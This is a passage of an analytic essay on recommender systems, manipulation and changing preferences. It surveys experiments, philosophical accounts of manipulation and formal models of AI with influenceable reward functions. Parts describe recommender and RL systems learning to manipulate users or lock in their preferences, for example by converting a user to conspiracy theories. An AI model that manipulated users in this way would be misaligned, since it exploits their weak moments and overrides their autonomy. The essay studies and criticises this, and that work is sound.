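Luo and colleagues regard this as the discovery of an existing taste, which is plausible, since a clip of under thirty seconds is unlikely to have created one. Their claim that the change also improved the match between people and content is less clear, because they infer it from engagement, and the extra viewing included hours when the platform's operator thought people should be asleep.

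Recommendations can also change what people choose without changing their tastes. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on the film website MovieLens, which found that recommending a film changed people's beliefs about it and made them more likely to watch it than merely showing it to them did. Someone who learns that a film is better than she thought may decide to watch it without any change in what she likes in films.

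Most experiments that look for changes in people's minds have measured political opinions, and the effects are usually small or absent. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some saw four recommendations, three of which shared its political slant, while others saw two from each side. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment found little effect from showing people increasingly extreme videos. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed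 what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions.

In the seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of policy priorities and current events. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

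Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found that turning off their algorithms did not change political attitudes. An experiment that removes a recommender may therefore miss changes the recommender has already caused.

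X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, but the experiment did not test whether the shift in people's opinions made them more engaged. It is therefore not evidence that X's system gained from the shift. The lasting effect of the payments in the screen-time study is the best sign that using a platform changes what people want, but that study did not vary the ranking.

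The field experiments are real evidence against the idea that feeds quickly cause large changes in most people's opinions. They provide less evidence about what people enjoy watching, which may be easier to change than their politics, and they are poorly suited to detecting the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. If a feed moved 2 percent of its users by half a standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the X experiment to detect.

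## Is it manipulation to feed a momentary desire?

When a shopping app shows the late-night shopper discounted coats after midnight, nobody forces her to buy or lies to her, but nobody reasons with her either. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between force and rational persuasion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that this area includes guilt trips and nagging but also dressing up for a job interview, and that philosophers have not agreed which parts of it are manipulation.

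Small details can change whether this case counts as manipulation. The software was trained to favour items that people buy, and it learned to show her coats at that hour. No employee chose this tactic or knows about her resolution. The photographs and prices are accurate, but she doesn't know that the hour affects what she sees.

### What the main definitions imply

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting vulnerabilities in the way she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. One of the paper's examples resembles the shopper's case. A doctor who advertises contact details on a health website is probably not manipulating anyone, but a psychiatrist would be if the advertisements went to people suspected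 of having depression, at the hours when they were thought to feel worst. The app also picks the hour when the shopper is weakest, and she can't see that it does. On this account, it manipulates her if someone intends the influence.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation mainly harms the process of deciding, so they object to it even when the outcome is good. If a well-meaning manipulator gets someone to eat better, that person is healthier but no longer understands why he acts as he does. Likewise, the shopper may attribute her purchases to a lack of willpower, when the timing of the display also played a part.

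An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising, supposing it worked as people imagine. Taken literally, this means the app doesn't manipulate the shopper, who sees the coat, looks at the price and decides. But it also means that guilt trips aren't manipulative. If we broaden the idea to cover any non-rational influence on a decision, it includes the coats shown at midnight, but also frightening pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, which few people would call manipulative.

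The philosopher Massimo Renzo proposes a narrower account, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. The midnight display makes it harder for the shopper to act on her reasons for stopping. But the company only wants to sell a coat and would be just as pleased if she had excellent reasons to buy one, so it isn't aiming at her failure, even though it profits from it.

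Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that beliefs, desires and emotions can be better or worse. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her attitudes fall short of such ideals, whether by tempting her, deceiving her or playing on her emotions. But this is manipulation only if the influencer himself thinks the attitude is less than ideal for her. A salesman who tempts a customer with a coat he believes she ought to want is not manipulating her. The company has no opinion about the shopper's desire for coats, so on this account it isn't manipulating her either. Some philosophers ask instead whether the desire really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. To apply their version, we would first have to decide whether the shopper's midnight desire is worse than her resolution.

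In a 2025 book, Noggle extended his account to cover pressure, such as nagging, which need not give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. He argues that manipulative pressure works because the target acts akratically, or against her own better judgement. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, and an akratic choice is one kind of mistake. This fits the shopper much better, because the purchase is a mistake by her own judgement.

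Akrasia isn't a perfect fit, because in the strict sense it requires her to think, as she taps, that she would do better not to. At half past midnight she may have talked herself into believing that one more coat is a sensible purchase. Another philosopher, Michael Cholbi, suggests an account that would cover this case. Temptation can wear down a person's resistance until she forms an intention that doesn't reflect her considered values, and a manipulator can use that.

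In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that the fault in manipulation lies in the influencer's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if he uses a method to get another person to do something and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons she has for doing it. Klenk first called this carelessness but in *Rethinking Manipulation* now prefers "indifference", because the earlier word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care.

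On Klenk's account, the company acts manipulatively because it wants the shopper to buy and would use the midnight display whether or not it gave her useful information. The display does reveal the low price, which is a reason to buy, but only as a side effect of showing what sells. The same is true of nearly everything in a feed ranked by engagement. A company whose app recommends a good novel to a keen reader, because such readers buy such novels, is just as indifferent to her reasons. Klenk accepts that his category is broad. It includes parents who steer small children without explaining themselves, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible. We therefore need an argument beyond his definition to decide whether the coat display is worse than the novel recommendation.

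Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) opens with eight test cases. In the first, a platform's AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, in order to maximise engagement, and some users seem to become addicted. Sunstein offers two quite different accounts of manipulation and doubts that a single definition could cover every case. He also wants to define manipulation before judging it, since a doctor might manipulate a patient for the patient's own good.

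Sunstein's earlier definition, from 2016, makes manipulation a matter of degree. An action is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The shopper can consider the coat and its price, but the app shows them to her at the hour when she thinks least clearly. The definition leaves open whether that engages her capacity sufficiently.

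Shlomo Cohen, in another book from 2025, denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. He instead compares each case with clear examples of treating a person like a mechanism. The features that count include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target and an intention to influence her mechanically. The midnight display has the first three, but the fourth is doubtful, so on this view it lies between clear manipulation and ordinary selling. Cohen also doubts Noggle's claim that pressure works through akrasia. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies scheduled a written debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026, with replies from four other philosophers due in March 2027.

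### When no person chose the tactic

Most of these definitions were written with human manipulators in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask how such definitions could apply to a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They find that definitions draw on four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward it is trained to maximise:

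> coats at the top of the screen → the shopper buys → higher reward

The system's reward depends on her purchase, so it has an incentive to influence whether she buys. It may fail to act on this incentive, for example because it has too little data. A system could also behave manipulatively without such an incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training text.

Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on such incentives from ones that do so by chance. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness or moral status, and they insist that the designers remain responsible. One definition they discuss, which Ashton adapted from criminal law, is that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can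 observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

The app meets most of these conditions for the shopper's purchase. It could have shown her something else, it records what she buys, and a sale raises its score. Whether it foresees that the display will cause the purchase depends on how the company trained it. An uplift model, which estimates the effect of the display, comes closer to foresight than a model that only predicts who will buy. Neither model intends her regret, since regret doesn't raise the app's score. At most, then, the software resembles a seller who wants the sale and doesn't consider whether the customer will regret it.

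Carroll and colleagues see problems whether or not a definition of manipulation requires intent. Researchers disagree about how to measure intent, and they often cannot see what a system predicts or values internally. However, a definition without intent would include accidents. If the app showed the shopper coats at midnight just once, while trying out items at random, the effect on her might be the same, but "manipulation" seems the wrong word.

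The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to this problem. We could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that software never manipulates, or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also ask whether the people responsible for the software took enough care to prevent manipulative tactics. Marcia Baron's work on human manipulators supports this last approach. She argues that a person can manipulate someone by aiming to get them to do what he wants while being reckless about how he does it, even if he doesn't realise that this is his aim. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post that mentions recommender systems, treats any influence that is not accidental as relevant, so it doesn't require finding an intention behind every tactic either.

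Looking at the company seems the most promising approach. It intended to raise sales, and it chose a method that searches for whatever raises them, including reaching customers in weak moments. A manager who tells his staff to sell by any means that work is responsible for the means they find. Not every tactic the software discovers is therefore manipulative, but it is a poor defence to say that no person designed the midnight display.

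Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But a known influence can be neither. If the shopper found out about the midnight display and objected to it, but still bought a coat, she wouldn't have accepted the influence, but nobody would have coerced her either, because she could have closed the app.

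Harm is no easier to determine. One definition Carroll and colleagues discuss compares how well off a person is after an action with how well off she would have been without it. Without the display, the shopper might have gone to bed or bought a more expensive coat elsewhere. The comparison also requires weighing her enjoyment of the coat against her broken resolution. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help pupils learn, even though such a program is useful only because it influences them.

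### Changing one fact at a time

The table applies the definitions to six versions of the case. It assumes that the company's aim of selling satisfies any requirement of intent.

| Version | Hidden influence | Noggle, 1996 | Noggle, 2025 | Klenk | Sunstein, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Yes | No | Yes, if she buys against her judgement | Yes | To some degree |
| She never resolved to stop | Only if the hour impairs her judgement | No | No | Yes | To some degree |
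| She has told the company | Yes | Yes, if someone there agrees with her | As above | Yes | To a greater degree |
| Her returns suggest regret | Yes | Unclear | As above | Yes | To some degree |
| The company explains the display | No | No | As above | Yes | To a lesser degree |
| A human shopkeeper does it | Yes, if he conceals it | Depends on his view of her desire | As above | Yes, if he is indifferent | To some degree |

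If the shopper has never resolved to stop and is happy with her coats, Noggle's later account no longer applies, because she isn't acting against her judgement. The hidden-influence account requires a vulnerability. Tiredness that clouds her thinking would be one, but liking coats more at night would not. Klenk's verdict stays the same because it depends on the company's attitude, not hers.

Suppose that she has resolved to stop and has said so in the app's settings, but the app keeps showing her coats. If an employee reads her message, agrees that the midnight desire is a lapse and leaves the display on, he is encouraging a desire that he thinks she would be better without, which is manipulation on Noggle's original account. If he thinks her resolution is silly, he is not manipulating her on that account, though it seems odd that contempt for her wishes should clear him. If nobody reads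 the message and the software merely uses it to predict purchases, nobody at the company has a view of her desire. The company would still be deceiving her if the settings page implied that it would act on what she wrote.

Returned goods are weaker evidence than a message, since coats often don't fit. But suppose the software predicts that she will return 70 percent of her midnight purchases, and shows her the coats anyway because the other 30 percent are profitable. Noggle's original account gives no clear answer on whether this is manipulation, because a predicted return rate is not an opinion about whether she ought to want coats. It would give one if the company's analysts concluded from the prediction that she was buying things she didn't really want.

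The company could instead use the returns to move coats down her screen at night without telling her. This could also be manipulation, though she might well be grateful for it. Susser and colleagues find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, since this works outside the customers' awareness and relies on a bias. Quietly demoting the coats works the same way. On Klenk's account it would also be manipulative, unless the company cared about showing her the reasons not to buy the coats.

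The accounts disagree most when the company explains its recommendations. Suppose a notice above the coats reads, "You often buy these after midnight, so we are showing them to you now." Susser and colleagues would say this is no longer successful manipulation, because a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other. They suspect that apparent cases of open manipulation are failed attempts to hide it.

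Klenk thinks this is a mistake and gives counterexamples. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of his aim. She relapses and he gets the job. In another, a woman who works in online marketing starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

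Klenk also objects that if openness rules out manipulation, whether a seller manipulates depends partly on how alert his customer is. A customer who could have seen through him then seems partly at fault, and governments have an excuse to educate the public instead of restraining the companies. Susser and colleagues could reply that an attempt to manipulate is bad even when it fails, but this reply doesn't apply to the alcoholic's rival, who never tried to hide anything. The alcoholic's case is the strongest objection to their account, and it resembles the shopper's because both people are trying to give something up. The notice may not protect the shopper much either, since targeted advertisements in the experiments remained more persuasive after a warning.

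The question of intent is easier with a human shopkeeper. He might notice that one customer comes in late and tired and buys coats she later regrets, so he hangs a discounted one by the door when he sees her coming. He is clearly capable of intending this, but we would still have to ask whether he hid his reasons and what he thought about her desire, so much of the disagreement isn't about software. He differs from the app mainly in what he can notice and how many people he can do this to. He might see her hesitate and ask whether she really needs another coat. The app can search for the time when each of its customers is most susceptible, and no one at the company has to meet them in person.

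### The case for giving people what they want

The shopper's midnight desire belongs to her as much as her resolution does. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (Sebo, 2014) argues that people have somewhat different beliefs and desires in different situations, so someone can rationally do what seems best from the standpoint of "part of me" while going against what seems best for "me" as a whole. On this view, akratic actions are not necessarily irrational or blameworthy. If the shopper's purchase is rational in this way, it is harder to call it a mistake, which Noggle's later account requires it to be.

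People's impulses can also reveal something about them that they missed on reflection. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A service that followed only her settled view of herself might never have shown her those series. Brown warns that people can misread their feeds, since a recommendation may reflect where they live rather than what they have watched. Still, a person's resolution can rest on a mistaken view of themselves, and a habit of tapping on coats may be a sign that it does.

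The shopper may also enjoy looking for bargains more than any other part of her day, and she is spending her own money. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice with the person, and that an autonomous person would not reject all of it. Romance, for instance, often involves behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative. People have had similar arguments about advertising since the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its targets to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Robert Arrington replied that advertising very rarely undermines anyone's autonomy, and Michael Phillips gathered extensive evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

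The charge of paternalism is the most serious. Sunstein explains why people object when others override their choices for their own good. People may know best what suits them, and if they don't, they can learn from their errors. They may also have a right to make errors because their lives are their own. Sarah Skwire similarly suggests that economists who call sales tactics manipulative may do so mainly because they consider the resulting purchases too irrational for anyone to have made freely. Educated people can then use the word "manipulation" to dismiss other people's tastes. Something also has to go at the top of the screen, so a company that leaves out the coats is steering the shopper too.

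This last argument is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The crowding doesn't excuse him. Similarly, although the app has to show items in some order, the company can avoid choosing one to exploit the hour when the shopper is most easily tempted.

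The argument from paternalism works against a company that hides the coats because it disapproves of them, but much less against one that stops timing them to her weak moments. She could still search for a coat at midnight and buy it in two taps, so nobody would be overriding her choice. If the company acts on a resolution she has told it about, it isn't even relying on its own view of what is good for her. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections that apply to manipulation as much as to paternalistic coercion. Manipulation and coercion both fail to respect a person's autonomy, and they replace her choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about her life. Someone who objects on either ground to hiding the coats for her own good therefore has reason to object to manipulating her into buying them.

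Sebo's argument shows that the desire is hers, but not that others may treat it however they like. A burglar-alarm salesman can abuse a frightened person's fear even though the fear is her own. And when the part of her that wants a coat buys one, it spends money that belongs to all of her. Pleasure should count too, and a company that asked customers how they felt about their purchases could reasonably appeal to it. But a company that measures only sales can't claim to act for the sake of customers' enjoyment, because it would still show her the coats if they brought her no pleasure.

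The defence partly survives these replies. If the shopper has made no resolution and shown no other sign of conflict, the company could only guess that she is mistaken about what she wants at midnight, and it would have no good basis for that guess. The defence is weakest once she has told the company that she wants to stop, because the company must then disregard what she said in order to keep selling to her.

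### Exploitation and failures of care

One can think the company is treating the shopper badly without calling it manipulation. Exploiting someone, in the ordinary moral sense, means taking unfair advantage of her need or weakness, whereas in Susser and colleagues' definition, exploiting a vulnerability mainly means making use of it. A trader who charges a stranded traveller fifty times the normal price for water exploits her in the ordinary sense, but he doesn't trick her or cloud her judgement. She understands the offer and is right to accept it. A father who secretly steers his son towards a healthier diet may be manipulating him without exploiting him in this sense.

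The stranded traveller is better off with the water than without it, so people can gain from a deal that exploits them. Allcott and colleagues found that people overuse social media platforms that are nevertheless worth a great deal to them. This shows only that people would rather have the service than not, and the company may still take unfair advantage of them while they use it. Defenders of the platforms therefore can't cite that value to rule out exploitation.

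Calling the midnight display exploitation requires saying what makes an advantage unfair, which is hard. All sellers profit from wants, and many honest ones profit from weak wills, such as bakeries that smell of fresh bread. The shopper's case goes further because the company profits from purchases that she herself considers losses. The company also chooses her weakest hour, which a bakery does not do, and it could still sell her coats at noon, when she is better able to refuse. None of these points depends on secrecy, so the charge of exploitation still applies if the company puts a notice above the coats. If she has never resolved to stop and is happy with what she buys, the first point no longer applies and the charge is much weaker.

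A company can also show too little care for people without setting out to take advantage of them. Suppose a man asks a barman at eight o'clock to stop serving him after two drinks, and the barman agrees. At ten the man asks for a third, and the barman pours it. The barman hasn't tricked him, and may not even have earned much from the drink, but he has let him down. How much care a seller owes depends on the relationship. We expect more from a doctor than from a market trader, and more from a barman who has agreed to help than from one who hasn't. Patricia Greenspan similarly explains that manipulation itself is wrong because it breaches the terms of a relationship.

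A shopping app is more like the market trader if it shows everyone the same products, and more like the barman if it keeps years of records about a customer, promises a service designed around her and invites her to say what she wants. In the second case, a company that never checks whether its software has found people's weak hours might be negligent, even if it doesn't know about the shopper. If it carries on after receiving her message, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

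Some philosophers think this is the better way to discuss such cases anyway. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, we should identify the specific feature that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so the label adds nothing to the complaint. Renzo has criticised her view, and its defenders would have to say which right the midnight display infringes, since the shopper has no obvious right not to be shown coats.

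Giving up the word "manipulation" would also have a drawback. People who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel that he has worked them like a machine, and a complaint about unfair advantage doesn't fully express that. If the shopper learned that software had found the half hour in which she was easiest to sell to, she might resent that more than the money she had spent. But she could still make a good case against the company by pointing out that it had profited from purchases she had asked it to help her avoid. She wouldn't have to prove that it had hidden anything or that its software had intentions.

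## Which preferences deserve respect when preferences change?

The case against the midnight display rests largely on the late-night shopper's resolution to stop. If months of flash sales have turned her into a bargain hunter who no longer wants to stop, even on calm reflection, anyone who wants to respect her considered preferences has to choose between her current preferences and her earlier ones. She may also never have had a settled preference.

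### Preferences that depend on the question or the menu

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) drew on two decades of research to argue that people often construct their preferences when they are asked about them. Part of the evidence is that equivalent ways of asking get systematically different answers. *Constructive Alignment* gives some examples. People can express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. They also view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are identical.

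Some constructed preferences fade quickly. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the app asked the shopper at noon whether she wanted to see fewer coats at night, she might form a preference just to answer the question and no longer hold it by midnight.

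Still, a preference can matter even if a question created it. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. He asks us to imagine that her frustration begins only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and that her desire to paint takes shape as she thinks about her answer. Brown accepts that she constructs this desire, but argues that she needs to understand herself to construct one that suits her. Whether the desire lasts, and whether it survives what she learns about living as a painter, seem more important than whether it existed before the question.

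Other preferences adapt to what is available. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People adapt like this without intending to. A viewer whose app never offers long films may stop wanting them, and could truthfully say she was happy with short ones. The app would then record a taste for short films that its own selection had produced.

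*Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take existing preferences at face value because inequality shapes what people want from work and how they speak up for themselves. But adapting can also be wise. A man who loses his hearing and comes to love painting has adapted to the options open to him, and it would be cruel to tell him that he really wants concerts. His contentment is a good reason to help him find paintings, even though it is poor evidence of what he would choose if he could hear.

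### Why a feed should sometimes change people

No recommender system could obey a ban on changing what users want, because any selection of posts influences people to some extent. A ban would also frustrate the many users who want their tastes to change, such as people who put on jazz playlists because they want to like jazz. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them, for fear of missing out on good food. A recipe app that always avoided mushrooms would leave that person with a dislike they don't want.

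A feed can also help people learn something that was already true of them. Recommendations led the journalist Ellie House to realise that she was bisexual. In an example invented by Brown, Hao, a man in his forties, knows he is bisexual but has been with his wife since his early twenties and rarely thinks about it. He notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people and concludes that he behaves like one of them. He begins to want to explore his bisexuality and to present himself as part of that community.

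Brown counts self-understanding as another part of being true to oneself, and he thinks we owe much of it to other people. A mother might ask her brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. A feed can also prompt such questions, and it draws on behaviour that people may never mention to friends or relatives.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms to learn about their own minds give up the job of making them up. He gives the example of a wristband that infers its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. It would be odd for her to announce that she is angry on the basis of the band's reading. Its predictions are based on similar people, and she may be an exception. Brown replies that Hao and House used their feeds to raise questions that they then had to answer for themselves, rather than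 simply deferring to the feeds. He adds that it can be rational to learn from similar people, for instance when deciding whether to have a child.

Brown worries more about people misreading feeds that reflect only where they live. Hao may see these posts because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. He already knew he was bisexual, so misreading them does him little harm.

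In another of Brown's invented cases, the mistake could do more harm. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family but now considers herself a progressive Muslim. When her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she still behaves like one, so she seeks out more progressive friends and limits contact with her conservative relatives. If she sees the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, she is trying to overcome a side of herself that may not exist.

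Farah's decision looks like a considered preference, because she reflected on it and endorses it. But she misunderstood the evidence about herself, so she was not adequately informed. Brown argues that recommenders should therefore explain their recommendations, and that saying "users like you" enjoyed a post isn't enough. Farah needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her neighbourhood. Giving people more control wouldn't necessarily help with this and could reduce what they learn. House, for example, would probably never have asked for the "sapphic" playlist that Spotify suggested to her.

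### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin argue that only a person's meta-preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A recipe app might give someone a taste for mushrooms by the same methods and to the same degree as a shopping app gives someone a taste for flash sales. Tracing causes and effects would not reveal that one person wanted the change and the other didn't.

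Franklin and colleagues distinguish several things a recommender would need to learn. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has what they call a righteous pleasure. Someone may want to keep even a guilty pleasure, so the recommender also needs to know what she wants to like in future. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone who hates mushrooms might be happy to acquire the taste by trying new dishes but object to acquiring it through manipulation. They cite a related view that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preferences they do.

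On this account, a recommender can fail people by changing them against their wishes or by keeping them from a change they want. Ashton and Franklin therefore reject treating a person's response to random recommendations as a safe shift, since a welcome change could differ from it. They suggest asking users for consent before showing them something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see.

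The proposal has a problem if the system also shapes the meta-preference, as Ashton and Franklin admit it could. Suppose the app shows the shopper coats alongside cheerful videos about how silly it is to feel guilty about shopping. She gives up her resolution and, by her new standards, welcomes the change in her tastes, which she would have condemned by her old ones. But if old standards always took priority, a woman who had learned excessive thrift from anxious parents could never legitimately outgrow it. Appealing to a still higher preference doesn't solve the problem, because the system might shape that too.

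Meta-preferences may at least be harder to shift. Ashton and Franklin point out that a new fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. The economist David George argued that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that we can still judge a change as long as the second-order preferences don't change with them. This suggests that if the shopper's resolution and her tastes changed together while the app was promoting both changes, her approval would be weak evidence that the app had treated her well.

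Many users have no relevant meta-preference, since few people have a view on whether they ought to enjoy cookery videos. Some do have views about being influenced. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a survey about AI in general, 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users. Some of them said they wanted to make their own decisions. Everyone else does not necessarily consent to such influence.

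A lack of complaints would not show consent either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted decisions in which people felt more influenced when the AI personalised its advice to their context. They did not rate the AI better or worse for it, and noticing the influence did not seem to help them resist it.

The company could ask users, but those who had never considered the matter might form an answer only because they were asked. Someone therefore has to choose a default for people without a meta-preference. Ashton and Franklin are right that we can't tell which preference changes are welcome from their causes alone, but their test doesn't help us choose that default.

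### Which version of a person should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace this single function with a family of them:

> R_θ(s, a, s′)

The value a person places on an action and the change it makes in the world depends on their cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, so the same event can have different values depending on the person's cognitive state when they judge it. A situation is called normatively ambiguous if no strategy the system could follow is best according to every cognitive state that could arise.

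In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he stays normal or returns to normal if he has already been converted. The ordinary Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown the theories at −100. The converted Bob values being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100.

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Leaving him alone for three steps earns 30. Showing him the theories each time earns −100 + 100 + 100, or 100, so the system converts him. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks approximate this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The researchers also prove a more general result for cases where only one change is possible and it can't be undone. If the user's average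 reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Judging the system by Bob's final preferences gives it even more freedom. One step is enough, because the converted Bob approves in retrospect. Using his initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out ordinary, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way and convert him again if he later lost interest by chance. The researchers call this reward lock-in.

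Serving a person's initial preferences can also require a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it.

A third person, Diana, is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she does, and she then also approves of being nudged when she is tired. The table shows what each of the eight rules in the paper would do, provided the system looks at least three steps ahead where the rule allows it.

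| Whose judgement counts | Bob, before conversion | Derek, before he writes | Diana, while tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | Nudges her |
| The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
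| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| One version chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

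Every general rule treats Bob and Diana the same because their cases are mathematically identical. Yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to get Diana off the sofa. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find Diana's case hard to judge, because she may have a right to be left in peace. But if we want to treat the two differently, we need a reason that the mathematical model leaves out. The researchers accept that a better model could in principle include the reason, such as that what Bob comes to believe is false, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

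Respecting a considered preference means choosing in advance which version of the person to respect. The researchers doubt that anyone could find the right version in practice. The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, for example, would have to know everything. Even the right choice could leave problems. Suppose that Derek still wants to be a poet after calm and informed reflection. A system that served this preference would make him a person who hates his life.

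Another option is to rely on what people endorse afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have argued that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that this standard fails if the nudge manipulated their judgement, and he suggests that people should approve both before and after the nudge. The last rule in the table extends his idea to every version of the person that could arise. It would allow the shopping app to give accurate sizes, which both the thrifty shopper and the bargain hunter would welcome. But it would rule out any influence that left even one possible version of the shopper worse off, and most real changes of taste would probably do that.

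The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts. Their model cannot directly express meta-preferences, since each version of a person evaluates what happens in the world but not the change from one set of preferences to another. They suggest adding meta-preferences, so their results don't refute Ashton and Franklin.

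### A limit on influence, and a baseline to measure it from

Kanwal and Tran, who wrote *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will influence what people want and propose to limit how much. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those on a baseline path:

> Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ | system] and E[θₜ | baseline]
>
> Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Here θₜ stands for her preferences at time t, B is the most total divergence allowed, and δ is the most allowed at any one time.

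Suppose we rate the shopper's fondness for bargains from 0 to 10. On the baseline path it stays at 4, while with the app it rises to 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 over four months. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the monthly limit δ is 2 and the budget B is 4, the app stays within the limit but exceeds the budget in the fourth month.

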